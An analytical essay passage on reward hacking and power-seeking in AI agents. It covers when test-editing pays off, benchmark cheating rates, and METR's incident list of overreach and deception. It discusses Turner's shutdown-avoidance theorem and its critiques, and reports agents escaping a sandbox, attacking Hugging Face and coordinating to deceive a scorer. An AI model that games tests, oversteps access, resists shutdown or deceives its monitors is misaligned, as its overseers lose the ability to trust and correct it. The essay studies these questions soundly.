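Suppose the coding agent completes a task honestly with probability 0.6, earning 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It can also edit the tests, which earns 1 if nobody notices and −1 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is q, editing has an expected reward of 1 − 2q, so honest work has the higher expected reward when q exceeds 0.2. On a harder task, where honest work succeeds only 10% of the time, q must exceed 0.45. A level of checking that prevents cheating on easy tasks may therefore fail to prevent it on hard ones.

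Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. In 72% of reward hacking cases, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the rate of reward hacking by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without lowering success on the tasks.

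In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat that they knew had been rejected. A careful maximiser of expected reward would have no reason to do this, so the calculation about detection doesn't explain all the cheating. Hardening works whatever the cause of the cheating, because it makes the assumption of a separate reward true.

The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The margins of error are wide, with Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% having an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of models with similar rates therefore means little, but the gap between the highest and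 lowest rates is clear.

Gray Swan's definition, as Faisal describes it, covers three kinds of behaviour, and only one breaks the assumption of a separate reward.

| What counts as cheating | What it shows in terms of the model |
|---|---|
| Tampering with the scorer | The reward is within the agent's reach |
| Reaching a goal in a way that undermines it | The reward leaves out something the designer cares about |
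| Crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross | The agent has more actions than the designer intended |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report. The agent didn't interfere with the scorer, and an MDP whose reward covered the other team's needs would describe the case well. A rate of 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that the model attacked its grader in 62.8% of runs.

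The UK government's AI Security Institute counts cheating differently, as behaviour that goes outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to review the records of each run and treats the results as lower bounds, because the reviewer may miss cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning.

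If an agent can reach everything else, its logs are the last defence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents with elements of both overreach and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. The assumed separation between agent and environment fails for tests and graders, but it held for the logs in these incidents.

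### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes a formal argument about AI risk that relies directly on MDPs. It examines what optimal policies have in common across many possible reward functions.

They define a state's power as the best value an agent can achieve from there, averaged over reward functions. They leave out the reward for the state itself, which the agent can't control, and rescale the result so that it stays bounded as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A state with no exit then has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbour and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

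The best-known consequence concerns shutdown. Suppose a controller can either switch off for good or stay on and settle permanently into condition A or B. If it maximizes its long-run average reward, only the reward of the final condition matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to off, A and B, and staying on is best in four of them. With nine lasting conditions besides off and ten different rewards, staying on is best in nine-tenths of the assignments.

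The general proof takes any reward function for which switching off is best and swaps the rewards of off and A, which makes staying on best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour staying on as favour switching off. "Most", in the theorem, means at least as many when we count every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, where running into a ghost leads to a single final state and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes possible.

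The proof needs most of the assumptions in the table. It assumes that the agent sees a Markov state, the transition rules are fixed, the reward depends only on the state, and the environment doesn't react to the policy. It also assumes that the policy is optimal, which in the shutdown result means optimal for long-run average reward. A related result holds for every discount factor but requires stricter symmetry between the agent's options.

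### What the count depends on

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the argument with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the set. If there are 100 of them, and A and B are the only alternatives, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 102. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to go there.

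Thorstad sees a dilemma. If the theorem predicts this behaviour, designers could deal with the threat by giving agents a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat the harmless states as nearly identical and ignore their number, counting states doesn't predict much about shutdown either.

Using the full history as the state causes the same problem. Suppose the controller sends one of two signals at each step, and the record includes its signals even after the machine is off. After ten more steps, there are 1,024 possible records if the machine is off and 1,024 if it is on. If the reward can be any function of the record, counting the records gives no advantage to staying on. Adding history to the state repairs many failures of the Markov property, but here it makes the result no longer hold.

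A defender can answer that real designers reward conditions in the world, not signals sent to a dead machine. I think that is right, but the conclusion then depends on which distinctions matter for the agent's goal, and these are assumptions of the theorem.

Thorstad also objects that the count is weak evidence about any particular agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not avoid the reverse values merely by luck. Adding more crimes to the list of possible actions would increase the number of bad value functions without making that person more likely to have one. Training likewise doesn't assign rewards to states at random. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They note that some assignments may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards without bad power-seeking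 incentives may be hard to specify.

Showing that an agent tends to avoid shutdown also doesn't show that it would harm people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Thorstad argues that an agent can have more power, as Turner and colleagues define it, and use it to benefit humanity. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

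The boundary between agent and environment also matters, because the theorem lets the agent choose whether to enter the off state. Turner and colleagues say that average-optimal agents would generally prevent deactivation "if physically possible". An operator may keep the switch out of the agent's reach, which removes that choice. An operator might also deploy only policies that accept shutdown in tests, so that a policy of resisting leads straight to the off state. The environment then depends on the policy, and the count no longer applies. This remedy is only as reliable as the tests, because an agent that recognises them may pass without accepting shutdown elsewhere.

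### Policies that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues write that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are partially observable, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal to learned policies. His 2022 paper with Prasad Tadepalli covers any decision-maker that is "retargetable", meaning that changing its parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another.

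An agent does not have to be optimal to qualify. Suppose an agent thinks of five plans at random and takes the best one. Swapping the rewards of off and A also swaps the probabilities that the agent ends up in each. The swapping argument therefore works as before, and most assignments of rewards still make the agent more likely to end up on than off. The proof no longer requires optimality, but it still counts parameter settings without showing which ones training produces.

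In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents. Many goals would produce the same behaviour in training, and these form the "training-compatible set". If none of the training tasks involved shutdown, the training data don't determine how much the agent values shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises their conclusion that an agent with a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also warns about inferring what trained policies do from what optimal ones do. Thorstad's objection still applies, because a system trained on a huge amount of human text may generalise differently from one whose goal was chosen at random from the set.

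Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) develops a more general version of the idea outside reinforcement learning. He concludes that the idea is more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This seems reasonable, because an agent's other aims easily outweigh a small gain in options.

Real systems have acquired access they were not given. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Extra access was useful for getting a high score, which fits the general idea behind the theorem. But all the agents were pursuing the same score,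 so the incident can't show that most goals would lead to the same behaviour.

Some incidents on METR's list came close in severity to what an agent would need to set up a minimal copy of itself outside its developers' control. METR judges that keeping such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities current agents have shown.
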